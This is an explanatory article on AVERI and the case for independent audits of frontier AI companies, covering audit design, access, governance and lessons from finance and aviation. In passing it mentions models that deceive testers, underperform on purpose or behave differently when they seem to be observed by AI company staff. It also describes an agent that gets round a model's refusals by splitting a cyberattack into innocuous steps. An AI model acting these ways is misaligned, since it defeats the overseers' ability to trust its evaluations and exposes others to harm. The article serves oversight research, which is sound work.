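# AVERI and the case for independent safety audits of frontier AI companies

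## What is AVERI, and who is behind it?

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US nonprofit that wants outside safety audits to become normal practice at the companies building the most capable AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it on 15 January 2026. Its staff study how auditors could examine an AI company, help write the standards those auditors would apply, and argue for policies that would give companies a reason to agree to audits, but AVERI does not sell audits itself.

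The companies in question develop frontier AI, which roughly means the best general-purpose systems of the moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the long paper published with AVERI's launch, counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best available. A model can therefore drop off the frontier without changing. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk. Its proposals apply to companies that train such models from scratch or extend them substantially, but not to firms that only build products on someone else's model. They also mostly exclude open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Much of the framework deals with getting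 an auditor inside a closed company, which is not always a problem with open-weight models.

Developers already test their own models before release. Staff run a model on benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks, and "red teams" act as attackers, trying to make the model do something it should not. The company then publishes some of the results in a technical report, often called a "system card". Outsiders take part in some of this work. But as Kahn (2026) pointed out at AVERI's launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, customers and governments mostly have to trust what the companies report about their tests.

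People use "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, but much of AVERI's case depends on the differences between them. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or describing the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or how a company decides that a model is ready for release. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. An assessment is any activity that includes evaluation or verification. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the result.

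In a frontier AI audit, in their sense, an outside auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against standards. The most demanding condition is that the auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. An academic who finds a flaw in a public chatbot has made a third-party assessment, perhaps a very good one, but not an audit. A contractor with privileged access to one model for a limited time comes closer, and work of roughly that kind can fit the lowest of the paper's four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

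### From OpenAI to AVERI

Brundage worked at the US Department of Energy, took a PhD in the social study of science and technology at Arizona State University, and held a research post at Oxford before joining OpenAI. He stayed there for "over six years" by his own count, or seven according to Kahn's article. In his October 2024 post *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he rose from research scientist to head of policy research and then to senior adviser for "AGI readiness". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-like general ability, and he advised the executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for it. The teams he led started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and drove its first several system cards, both among the practices he now considers insufficient.

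Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI had little to do with auditing itself. The company had become so prominent that he could no longer publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, and had helped write several versions of them, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, since people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. And he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He left on fairly friendly terms. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he encouraged most people who could work there to do so.

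Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit. He did not yet say that it would concern audits, but one of the six research interests he listed was close to that subject. He argued that companies cut corners on safety partly because each assumes that its rivals are doing so and cannot check. A company that could prove its own good conduct would weaken that excuse, but the proof might expose trade secrets or details that criminals could misuse. He noted that arms control agreements face the same difficulty, because a country has to show that it is complying without revealing what it wants to protect.

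By then the auditing idea was several years old. In 2020, while at OpenAI, Brundage was lead author of "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", which proposed third-party auditing as one way for developers to make claims that others could check, and connected it to the danger of an AI arms race. It came out more than two years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone outside the companies was examining their systems, and the 2026 paper has replaced it as the full statement of the proposal. The 2020 paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that Brundage had settled on auditing well before he left OpenAI.

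### The reasons given at the launch

Brundage told Kahn that working at OpenAI had taught him that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" and that nobody forces them to bring in outside experts. By contrast, he said, independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners to make sure they will not catch fire.

The complaint was slightly overstated even in January, since Kahn's own article describes a European code of practice that calls on developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. By the end of the year it was even less accurate. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, though amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. In early December, the White House announced that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors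 by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Whether they will be auditors in Brundage's sense depends on how much non-public information they get to see. It is also unclear whether anyone yet knows how to do the job, since Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found AI systems changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

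In *The Launch of AVERI*, the blog post that announced the institute, Brundage made the broader argument that people can agree on auditing without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Even if AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, he argued, there is a precedent for outside scrutiny, since whole industries grew up to make electrical goods safe and to stop thieves from stealing credit card details. If AI is more dangerous than those technologies, the case for scrutiny is stronger.

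This argument supports some scrutiny, but it does much less to settle how much is needed, and more scrutiny costs more money. Somebody who thinks of AI as the new electricity will accept a far lighter audit than somebody who fears it could enable a permanent dictatorship, one of the worries Brundage mentions. The founding paper acknowledges this to some extent by offering several assurance levels instead of a single standard audit, in part because different motives for auditing sometimes call for different designs.

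The same post has a chart of how much outside scrutiny various technologies receive. Brundage made it by asking several AI systems to score the technologies and to estimate the most deaths a single incident had caused. He rightly tells readers not to take the details too seriously, since such a chart is an illustration rather than evidence. But he considers one pattern in it robust, which is that scrutiny either rises sharply after an accident that kills many people or grows slowly over decades. He told Kahn that he hopes to have AI auditing in place before the crisis.

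### A paper with 48 authors

The latest version of *Frontier AI Auditing* lists 48 authors, five of whom were at AVERI. The rest came from universities, policy institutes, firms, and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The list includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and an employee of UL Solutions, a company that began in the safety testing of electrical goods. No author lists a frontier AI developer as an affiliation. That helps the paper's independence, but some authors work for organisations that could gain if auditing becomes common, including UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer.

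According to a note on the first page, each of the 48 authors contributed substantial writing, research or review to one or more sections, and authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim by the author or the author's employer. The one exception is Brundage, the corresponding author. The list is therefore good evidence that many specialists thought the project worth their time, but no evidence that, for example, Bengio or METR supports a particular recommendation.

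### Mission and lines of work

AVERI's mission is to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". These goals conflict somewhat, because thorough audits of a few willing companies would miss the careless ones, while rushing to audit every company could produce many worthless audits. Brundage divides the work into standards, audit research and engineering, and policy.

Standards come first because the founding paper sets out a vision, and auditors need something much more detailed to work from. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, and some of its staff helped to write the forum's first standard, AEF-1, on the independence, access and transparency of evaluations. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a gold one. A gold standard would have to specify practical details, such as when a company should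 let auditors see how it trains its models, whether those conversations should take place on the company's premises, and whether auditors should use company-issued laptops to benefit from the money the company has already spent on security.

The engineering work is meant to make audits technically possible and cheap enough to repeat. One example is BenchRisk, which AVERI co-founder Sean McGregor and colleagues developed to grade the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and then vouch for them, or decline to, without revealing their contents.

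On policy, AVERI wants to raise demand for audits through private levers, such as insurance prices and large firms' purchasing rules, and public ones, such as legal protection for auditors whose findings are unwelcome to a company. Brundage also worries that demand could grow too fast, because auditors facing unrealistic deadlines might produce low-grade audits for profit. He therefore wants someone to check the auditors. His model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States set up after Enron and other accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

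### Why a think tank and not an audit firm

"We're a think tank," Brundage told Kahn, adding that AVERI was not seeking Fortune 500 customers. He expects existing accounting, assurance and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do the audits. Few people have both the technical and governance skills needed, and AI companies can outbid auditors for those who do. He therefore imagines mixed teams that might include people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security by attacking it, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps an academic.

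Kahn reported that AVERI had no interest in conducting audits itself, but Brundage announced plans for pilot audits, with the aim of going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". A pilot from August 2026 is part of this work. Testing a method with one company is still very different from selling it to dozens, and AVERI has a good reason not to sell audits. It expects to do some of what the PCAOB does, using "soft pressure" where the PCAOB has legal powers. If it judged other auditors while competing with them for clients, it would have much the same conflict of interest that it objects to in AI companies. The drawback of this arrangement is that AVERI depends on persuasion, because it has no authority to make a company open its files.

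### Staff, board and advisers

AVERI's launch post lists seven staff: Brundage, the executive director, McGregor, Carly Tryens, George Balston, Grace Werner, A. Feder Cooper and Stone Addington. McGregor, the lead research engineer, also heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, according to MIT's profile *Sean McGregor*. Brundage sits on the board with Max Henderson and Mike McCormick.

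AVERI's five advisers are Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank; Bri Treece of Fathom, a nonprofit that has donated to AVERI; the computer scientists David Duvenaud and José Hernández-Orallo; and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield was previously a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, according to ARI's *Board of Advisors*. Ball, Treece and Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote the founding paper, which has 48 authors.

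Patricia Paskov was one of the paper's outside authors, at Oxford University's AI governance initiative, and has since become AVERI's director of standards. She and Brundage now also supervise research fellows through MATS, a training programme. The projects listed in MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* include designing a PCAOB for AI and keeping a running survey of auditing rules, standards and firms. AVERI has also advertised for a cybersecurity lead, whose duties include designing secure systems for audits, according to Built In Vancouver's *AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)*.

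According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI had at its launch raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff and two years of work, and it accepts free use of AI models but no cash from frontier developers. It is also tied to the industry through its founder, who spent years at OpenAI, and its pilots, which need companies willing to cooperate. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (April 2026), Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed how AVERI can stay close enough to AI companies to understand them while remaining independent.

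## Why have outside audits if companies already test their own models?

An AI company knows its own models better than outside auditors can. It has the weights, the training records, and more staff and computing power than they do. An outside audit will therefore not always find something the company missed. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits at least as much because people outside the company need good reason to believe what it reports.

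Their argument starts with secrecy. Companies can't simply publish everything relevant to safety for anyone with the right skills to check, because some of it should stay secret. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a full description of a model's safeguards makes them easier to get around. Companies also have trade secrets and customers' data to protect. Much of the rest would mean little to readers without specialist training.

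Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less useful over time. Companies may use some powerful systems only internally, or sell them, with fewer guardrails, only to selected customers. They may publish less as criminals and governments misuse models more. When several models work together on a hard problem, the final answer reveals little about how they reached it. A more capable model might also deceive its testers or perform badly on purpose.

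Company staff may find some of this harder to notice. Krywko described an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are a problem for a company that relies on its employees' tests, and for auditors too if a model can recognise them.

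Even a company with no secrets would have a reason to go easy on itself. It wants to build the most capable model, release it soon and win customers, but it also has to decide whether that model is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Their evidence is thin. They cite a press report about a leading OpenAI researcher who said, when he resigned in 2024, that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But the case for outside audits does not depend on much proof of misconduct. Customers who cannot tell a careful company from a lenient one have to discount what both report, even though the careful one has spent more on safety.

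Outsiders may also notice problems that insiders miss. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and no company employs every kind of expert it might need. In the paper's best example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release and found safety problems, which the companies then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing can help, but weaker evidence for the paper's own proposal, because the testers worked for governments.

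Outside expertise is also hard to assemble. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, or it cannot audit that role. By that standard, an organisation with a few dozen staff could not audit a frontier company on its own.

An auditor who has worked with several companies can also compare their practices, spot unusual ones, and pass on what works. No company can do this alone because it can't see its rivals' internal records. The benefit depends on wide participation, though. If only the careful companies pay for audits, they spend time and money that their careless rivals don't. Auditors may also find it hard at times to share lessons without revealing clients' secrets.

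The rest of the argument is commercial. A hospital that wants to use a model could rely on a shared audit instead of doing its own investigation of the developer, and could show that it had taken reasonable care if something later went wrong. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and large buyers will start asking for audits for similar reasons. Aviation offers a precedent. Industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential until the government made flying safer.

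### Does the argument hold for a "normal technology"?

None of these steps depends on AI being unusually dangerous, so Brundage thinks people who see AI as a normal technology should accept them too. His launch post mentions everyday worries, such as models that delete users' files or invent legal cases. A company can be lenient with itself about these problems as easily as about weapons risks.

But not all normal technologies have outside auditors. Under the EU's product rules, which the founding paper describes with approval, manufacturers can declare their own products safe. They must test against agreed standards, keep detailed technical documents and accept legal responsibility for any harm, while regulators make spot checks and can order recalls. Only high-risk products need a design review by an accredited outside body.

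Someone who thinks of AI as another household appliance could therefore call for standards, spot checks and liability, but not audits. Brundage's case for giving auditors deep access to a company's files requires the further assumption that AI is at least as risky as the more dangerous ordinary technologies. That assumption seems fair for systems that can help with cyberattacks.

### Lessons from other industries

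Outside testing can grow very large: the mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Manufacturers will pay for such tests when customers avoid products that lack a trusted mark, although Brundage and colleagues add that a legal requirement has often been needed to get every manufacturer to take part.

Product testing differs most from AI auditing in what is being tested. A laboratory can take a vacuum cleaner apart and check it for hazards that engineers have understood for decades, and the design will be much the same next month. An AI company can change its model overnight, and most outside testers cannot look inside it. Researchers are also still learning what to look for.

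The Boeing 737 MAX is the paper's main warning against self-certification. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated more and more of its work to manufacturers, until Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts for the MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA's interests inside the company reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. When technical experts objected, managers often overruled them. Congress limited self-certification in 2020.

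The survey figures illustrate what happens when people have to judge their own employer's product, but they do not show that private auditors would have done better. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because agencies like the FAA struggle to match private salaries, but that could equally mean that the FAA needed more money and should have kept the work. The FAA could also ground an aircraft, and few governments have comparable power over an AI model. The harm from an AI model may also be hard to trace, unlike a plane crash, which everybody notices.

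Penetration testing is closer to AI evaluation in its methods. A company hires experts to attack its computer systems, and they look for small weaknesses that they can combine into a serious break-in. They report what they find, the company fixes it, and they may try again. This shows that testers can think like enemies and still work well with a client. But a failed attack proves little, because a real attack by a hostile state may succeed where a simulated one failed. Similarly, the worst behaviour that evaluators find in a model is only a lower bound on what it can do.

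Penetration testers mainly serve the client, who pays to hear bad news in private. An AI audit is supposed to inform outsiders as well, and the company may not want them to hear the bad news.

Financial auditing deals with this situation, and Brundage and colleagues draw on it more than on any other field. Accountants examine a company's private records and tell outsiders whether its public statements are credible. In the AI version, the system card would take the place of the financial statement, and the auditor would examine the company's safety and security measures as an accountant examines internal financial controls.

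Financial auditing also shows how outside audits can fail. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing these fees if it upset Enron, and it could end up auditing work it had helped to design. The US tightened the rules afterwards, but the paper cites Wirecard, the German payments company, as a later case in which pressure to keep a large client could distort an auditor's judgement. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

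AI auditors could find it even harder than accounting firms to stay independent. An accounting firm can have thousands of clients, but only a few companies build frontier AI, so a specialist auditor would almost inevitably depend on a handful of clients. Accountants can also check a company's books against long-established rules, but no such rules exist for judging whether an AI company is safe.

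#### The expectations gap

Accountants use "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises and what the auditor has agreed to do. Many people believe a clean audit means there was no fraud. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

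The gap could easily be wider in AI. People may hear "audited" and understand "safe", when the auditor has checked a few claims about one model and assumed the company was telling the truth. The paper proposes giving every audit an assurance level and stating its scope clearly. This will help expert readers, but it is less likely to help members of the public who see only a headline. Accountants have worded their reports carefully for decades without closing the gap in their own field.

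### Outside assessment in December 2025

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. They compared current practice along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Situation in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies reported outside tests sparsely and inconsistently, often leaving out the methods and sometimes the testers' names. |
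| Access | Most evaluators had black-box access, meaning that they could only send a model inputs and read its outputs. A few, mostly at government institutes, saw more. |
| Rigour | Methods and effort varied a lot. Many benchmarks had quality problems, and red teaming depended on the testers' skill. |
| Standardisation | Standards were new, though developing fast. Evaluators usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts. |
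| Continuous monitoring | Evaluators took snapshots, and companies often updated their systems without letting them look again. |
| Scope | Evaluators mostly studied models. They rarely examined safeguards, and even more rarely a company's practices or safety culture. |
| Scale and independence | A few developers took part, voluntarily. Evaluators relied on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. |

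Time may have been the worst constraint. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days, while certification in aviation takes months. The organisations devoted to this work probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Computer security was better covered, since some leading developers already hired conventional security auditors. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its release.

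The authors relied on their own experience where they could not find published sources. Several of them work for evaluators that would benefit from better access, but the contracts are confidential, so people who have worked under them are among the few who can describe the conditions.

Some outside reviews in 2026 went further than this baseline, but the problem of who chooses the tester remained. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), AI safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had selected. "Entirely" seems too strong, given the work of the government institutes, but those institutes also need the companies' cooperation.

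### Publishing more, or trusting the companies

Governments could instead make companies publish more. California did so with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argued that how the state implements the law will matter well beyond California. Publication is probably much cheaper than an audit. It also lets anyone examine what companies disclose, including critics no company would hire, without having to trust an auditor's judgement.

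Brundage and colleagues treat disclosure as a baseline for audits to build on. Audits need it because if a company claims only that it thought about safety before a release, people learn little from an auditor confirming the claim. But publication alone cannot show that a claim is true or that a redaction was justified. An auditor who has read the full version can vouch for both. Whistleblowers can also expose a false claim, and the paper supports protecting them, but this works only if someone inside the company knows the claim is false and is willing to say so.

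The case for leaving safety testing to the companies is stronger than Brundage's phrase about checking "their own homework" suggests. Most leading developers already do some testing because of concern for their reputation, the law and competition. They also have the best tools for it. By the paper's own account, outside assessors put in a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams, and a hurried audit might do harm by giving false reassurance.

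However, an auditor can check how the company ran its tests, and whether the results support its conclusions, without repeating every test. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried assessing each other's models. A rival has the necessary skills and some motive to find faults, but it may hesitate to publish harsh findings about a company that is about to test its models in return.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed, at least on paper, that internal testing is not enough. They promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan noted that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have also given themselves until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, so the auditors may arrive a month before some of the standards they could check are in place.

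### Government testers or private auditors?

AISI and CAISI already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that expanding these government bodies would work as the main system, because most governments struggle to hire and retain rare specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. They also worry about concentrating power in governments, which will regulate AI companies anyway and make national security decisions that affect them. A government that also audited the companies could more easily start investigations for political reasons.

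Private auditors might also have an advantage when rival countries want to check each other's AI companies. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors look deeply into its companies, but both might accept an independent intermediary. The paper also cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing.

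They want governments to oversee private auditors, because they expect audits to turn into "compliance theater" otherwise. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits. The plan resembles financial auditing and includes an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

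The paper's own figures weaken its claim about expertise. Britain's AISI reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while two of the best-known private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, had roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 staff respectively. CAISI had far fewer resources than AISI, which suggests that the problem is some governments' budgets more than government itself. Private evaluators also have to compete with AI companies' salaries. Private auditing can concentrate power too, since a handful of large organisations dominate product testing.

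In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic case for a large public role. They compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, and rated each on "criticality", which combines how uncertain the risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify compliance, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. They were heavily involved in auditing aircraft and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, while private parties did most of the auditing of radio devices and companies' annual reports.

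Because frontier AI has few developers, uncertain risks and very sensitive information, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take a direct part in tests that examine a model's internals for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Under public oversight, private auditors could handle much of the rest, including reviews of a company's governance and security and many tests of a model's outputs. A jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

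This comparison raises a problem for the founding paper, whose main model is financial auditing. Stein and colleagues place financial auditing among the less critical cases, where the potential harm is fairly low and auditors can check claims without elaborate trials. Aviation looks like a better model if frontier AI could help someone build biological weapons.

But Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked. Governments tend to run the most critical audits, but this does not prove that they should. The 737 MAX crashes happened in aviation, one of the clearest cases of heavy public involvement. Stein and colleagues also wrote that the criticality of advanced AI was unclear.

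The two proposals share an author, Robert Trager, and both combine public and private work. They differ mainly over who should examine the most dangerous capabilities from the inside. Public testers have the stronger case for that job, because they can get security clearances and do not need the company to hire them again. An agency can test a model without having the power to block it, so this would not require a government licence for every model, an approach Brundage thinks will "rarely if ever" be right for AI. Private firms have a better claim to review how a company makes decisions and protects its systems, because they already do similar work in other industries.

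## What would an audit of a whole AI company examine?

A private auditor would review how an AI company makes decisions and protects its systems. Brundage and colleagues limit these audits to risks where harm follows directly from something the company did or failed to do, and they sort these risks into four categories.

- **Intentional misuse** is the use of a model to do harm, as when a criminal gets it to write code for a cyberattack.
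- **Unintended behaviour** is a system doing something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files. The authors also put loss of control here, including the case of a model that skilfully pursues goals nobody meant it to have. Some other classifications treat that as a separate category.
- **Information security** covers theft and sabotage. A spy might copy a model's weights, or an employee might leak customers' data.
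- **Emergent social phenomena** are harms that grow out of the way people and AI systems interact. A user may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for instance, although nobody has misused it and it works as designed.

In each category, an audit's standards come from the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. According to the paper's comparison, company policies, the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice all fully cover information security, but only the EU code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour. The two state laws don't cover emergent social phenomena, so an auditor examining emotional dependence would have the fewest standards to apply.

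The authors also chose not to design their framework for "structural" risks. For example, people may lose skills because they hand their analytical work to AI, the economy may change drastically, and a society that relies on AI everywhere will suffer more from a power cut. They do not object to audits of such risks.

This is reasonable, since inspecting one company's files would reveal little about the whole economy. But the boundary with the fourth category is unclear. The framework covers a chatbot that makes a teenager dependent on it but not one that leaves millions of students worse at reasoning, even if the same design choice caused both. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people.

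Brundage and colleagues tested their categories against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as ones with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very serious harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is a decent check for harms that the public can see, but a poor one for stolen weights or a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, because an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported.

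### Why the company and not the model?

Most outside evaluators study a model, often the one the company is about to release. Brundage and colleagues think the company as a whole matters most, because an auditor can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that made it. They call this an abstraction error, which means treating findings about one part, or a simplified version, as if they described the whole. Auditors are especially likely to make this error at AI companies, where much is secret and changes fast, and the easiest things to examine may not be the riskiest.

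The paper describes four ways to make the mistake, all of which can be illustrated with an invented company, Larkspur. Larkspur's main product is a chatbot. Outside auditors spend six weeks trying to make it help with cyberattacks. It nearly always refuses, and a filter catches most of what gets through. The auditors report, truthfully, that they found no serious problem.

**Portfolio blindness.** Larkspur's auditors happened to test its best-behaved model, and a reader who takes that model as typical will think the company safer than it is. Larkspur's engineers write code with a newer, more capable model that has not finished its safety training and has permission to change the company's own software. A government contractor uses a version that refuses fewer requests. Real companies also have partly trained models, previews for business partners and versions tailored to particular customers.

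**Configuration drift.** Three weeks after the audit, Larkspur lets the chatbot browse the web and run code. It also loosens the filter because customers have complained about needless refusals. The weights haven't changed, so Larkspur can truthfully say that outside auditors tested the model, but nobody has tested the product that customers now use. The same problem can exist from the first day of an audit if the company gives the auditors a test copy with different settings from the real product.

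Larkspur also sells an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by repeatedly calling the model and giving it software tools. A user asks the agent to break into a firm's network. The agent's software splits the job into twenty small steps and sends each one to the model separately. The model would have refused the whole job, but it completes every step because each looks like routine computer maintenance.

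Testing only the model can also make a company look worse than it is. A model that tends to deceive users may do little harm if the company has strong controls, which such a test would miss.

**Strong product security but weak internal security.** Larkspur protects its chatbot well by checking who its users are, limiting how many requests they can send and watching for abuse. But the model's weights are on a research server that dozens of contractors can access. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter, which makes the auditors' findings about the filter irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and they suspect there have been other thefts that are not publicly known.

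The six-week report was accurate, but customers could easily take it as approval of the whole company. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells AI assurance, gave the same warning about narrow assessments in *Schellman CEO*.

Brundage and colleagues say that abstraction errors are not rare edge cases. They do not count how often such errors have made real assessments misleading, and there have been too few audits to make such a count practical. But the mechanisms are plausible, and drift and weak internal security are familiar problems in ordinary software.

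A better objection is that examining everything takes a long time. Auditors who tried to cover all of Larkspur might miss a flaw in the chatbot that six weeks of concentrated work would have found. The paper therefore allows individual audits to be narrow, as long as the auditor lists the assumptions that connect the part to the whole and other audits cover the rest. Somebody then has to keep track of what all the audits show together, and the paper calls for researchers to develop an "organizational safety and security case" to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the organizational version would cover a whole company. The paper treats its own assurance levels as only an early step towards such a case.

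### What auditors need to see

Under this proposal, a lead auditor combines evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance.

To examine models and systems, the auditors would first want a list of them, including models in development and those that only staff use. They would then need several versions of the important models. They would test the version that customers use to see how the safeguards perform, and a version with most of its safeguards removed to see what the model could do if they failed, since its refusals may otherwise hide its abilities. To answer some questions, they would have to train the model further themselves or look at its internal workings. They would also need the standing instructions that the company gives the model, the filter settings, the rules for sending a request to one model or another, and the logs. At Larkspur,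 the auditors would have found the engineers' model on the list and seen in the logs that the chatbot's settings had changed.

An audit would examine hardware partly because someone with access to the machines may be able to steal or alter what is on them. Examining hardware can also help auditors notice models the company hasn't disclosed. In compute accounting, auditors compare the computing power a company has with the uses it has declared. Suppose Larkspur owns 50,000 AI chips. Running day and night for 90 days, they supply 108 million chip-hours. If the company's records explain only 95 million, the missing 13 million would be enough to keep about 6,000 chips running for the whole period. Some chips may have been idle, the company may have kept poor records, or it may have trained a model in secret.

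Brundage and colleagues consider such a gap informative even when the company is honest, because it suggests that the company does not fully understand its own activities. But they admit that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that in less thorough audits, auditors will probably have to trust what the company says about its computing power.

Governance covers who makes decisions, who can stop a release, and what happens after an incident. Auditors would read board minutes, decision logs, approval emails, incident reports and internal risk assessments. They would interview executives, board members and the employees who run particular processes. The paper's list of possible sources also includes sitting in on meetings and casual conversations with staff.

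Auditors examine governance because it affects how far they can trust the rest of the evidence. Larkspur's policy may require its head of safety to approve every release. If the logs show that the last three approvals all came late at night, hours before launch, the auditors have reason to look harder at the tests behind them. Interviews can reveal a habit of cutting corners that no document mentions. But this evidence is less reliable than a test result, because employees can guess what an auditor hopes to hear, and a company that expects an audit can write its minutes to look good.

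Each additional kind of access creates another way for secrets to leak. Some proposed remedies come from company mergers, where "clean teams" see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on laptops that it monitors, and technical methods such as secure enclaves may eventually let them test a model without seeing its secrets. Auditors also need to keep their tests confidential, because a company that can watch them can prepare for the next ones. Carly Tryens of AVERI argued in August 2026 that rules on audits often require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). She wanted policymakers to be ambitious in requiring access that is both deep and secure.

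### From scoping to report

An audit would begin with a contract that sets out its scope, its aims and the auditor's responsibilities. The auditor also needs criteria for what counts as enough evidence of safety, security or good risk management. Brundage and colleagues want these criteria to exist before the audit starts. The criteria can come from laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own promises, with experts filling the gaps. Within that framework, the auditor chooses the methods and measures and decides what counts as success or failure, because a company making those choices could pick the tests it expected to pass.

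The authors also suggest pre-registration, a practice from science in which researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This makes it harder to change the criteria afterwards to fit the results. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope, because some problems are discovered only during the audit. If Larkspur's auditors find an unfamiliar model in a log, they should be able to investigate it. These two aims conflict a little, so an auditor would have to make clear which findings came from planned tests and which from following a lead.

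If the company refused to hand something over, an independent mediator would settle the dispute quickly, so that the company could not wait until the audit ran out of time. If the company had no good reason to refuse, the auditors should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditing standards already provide.

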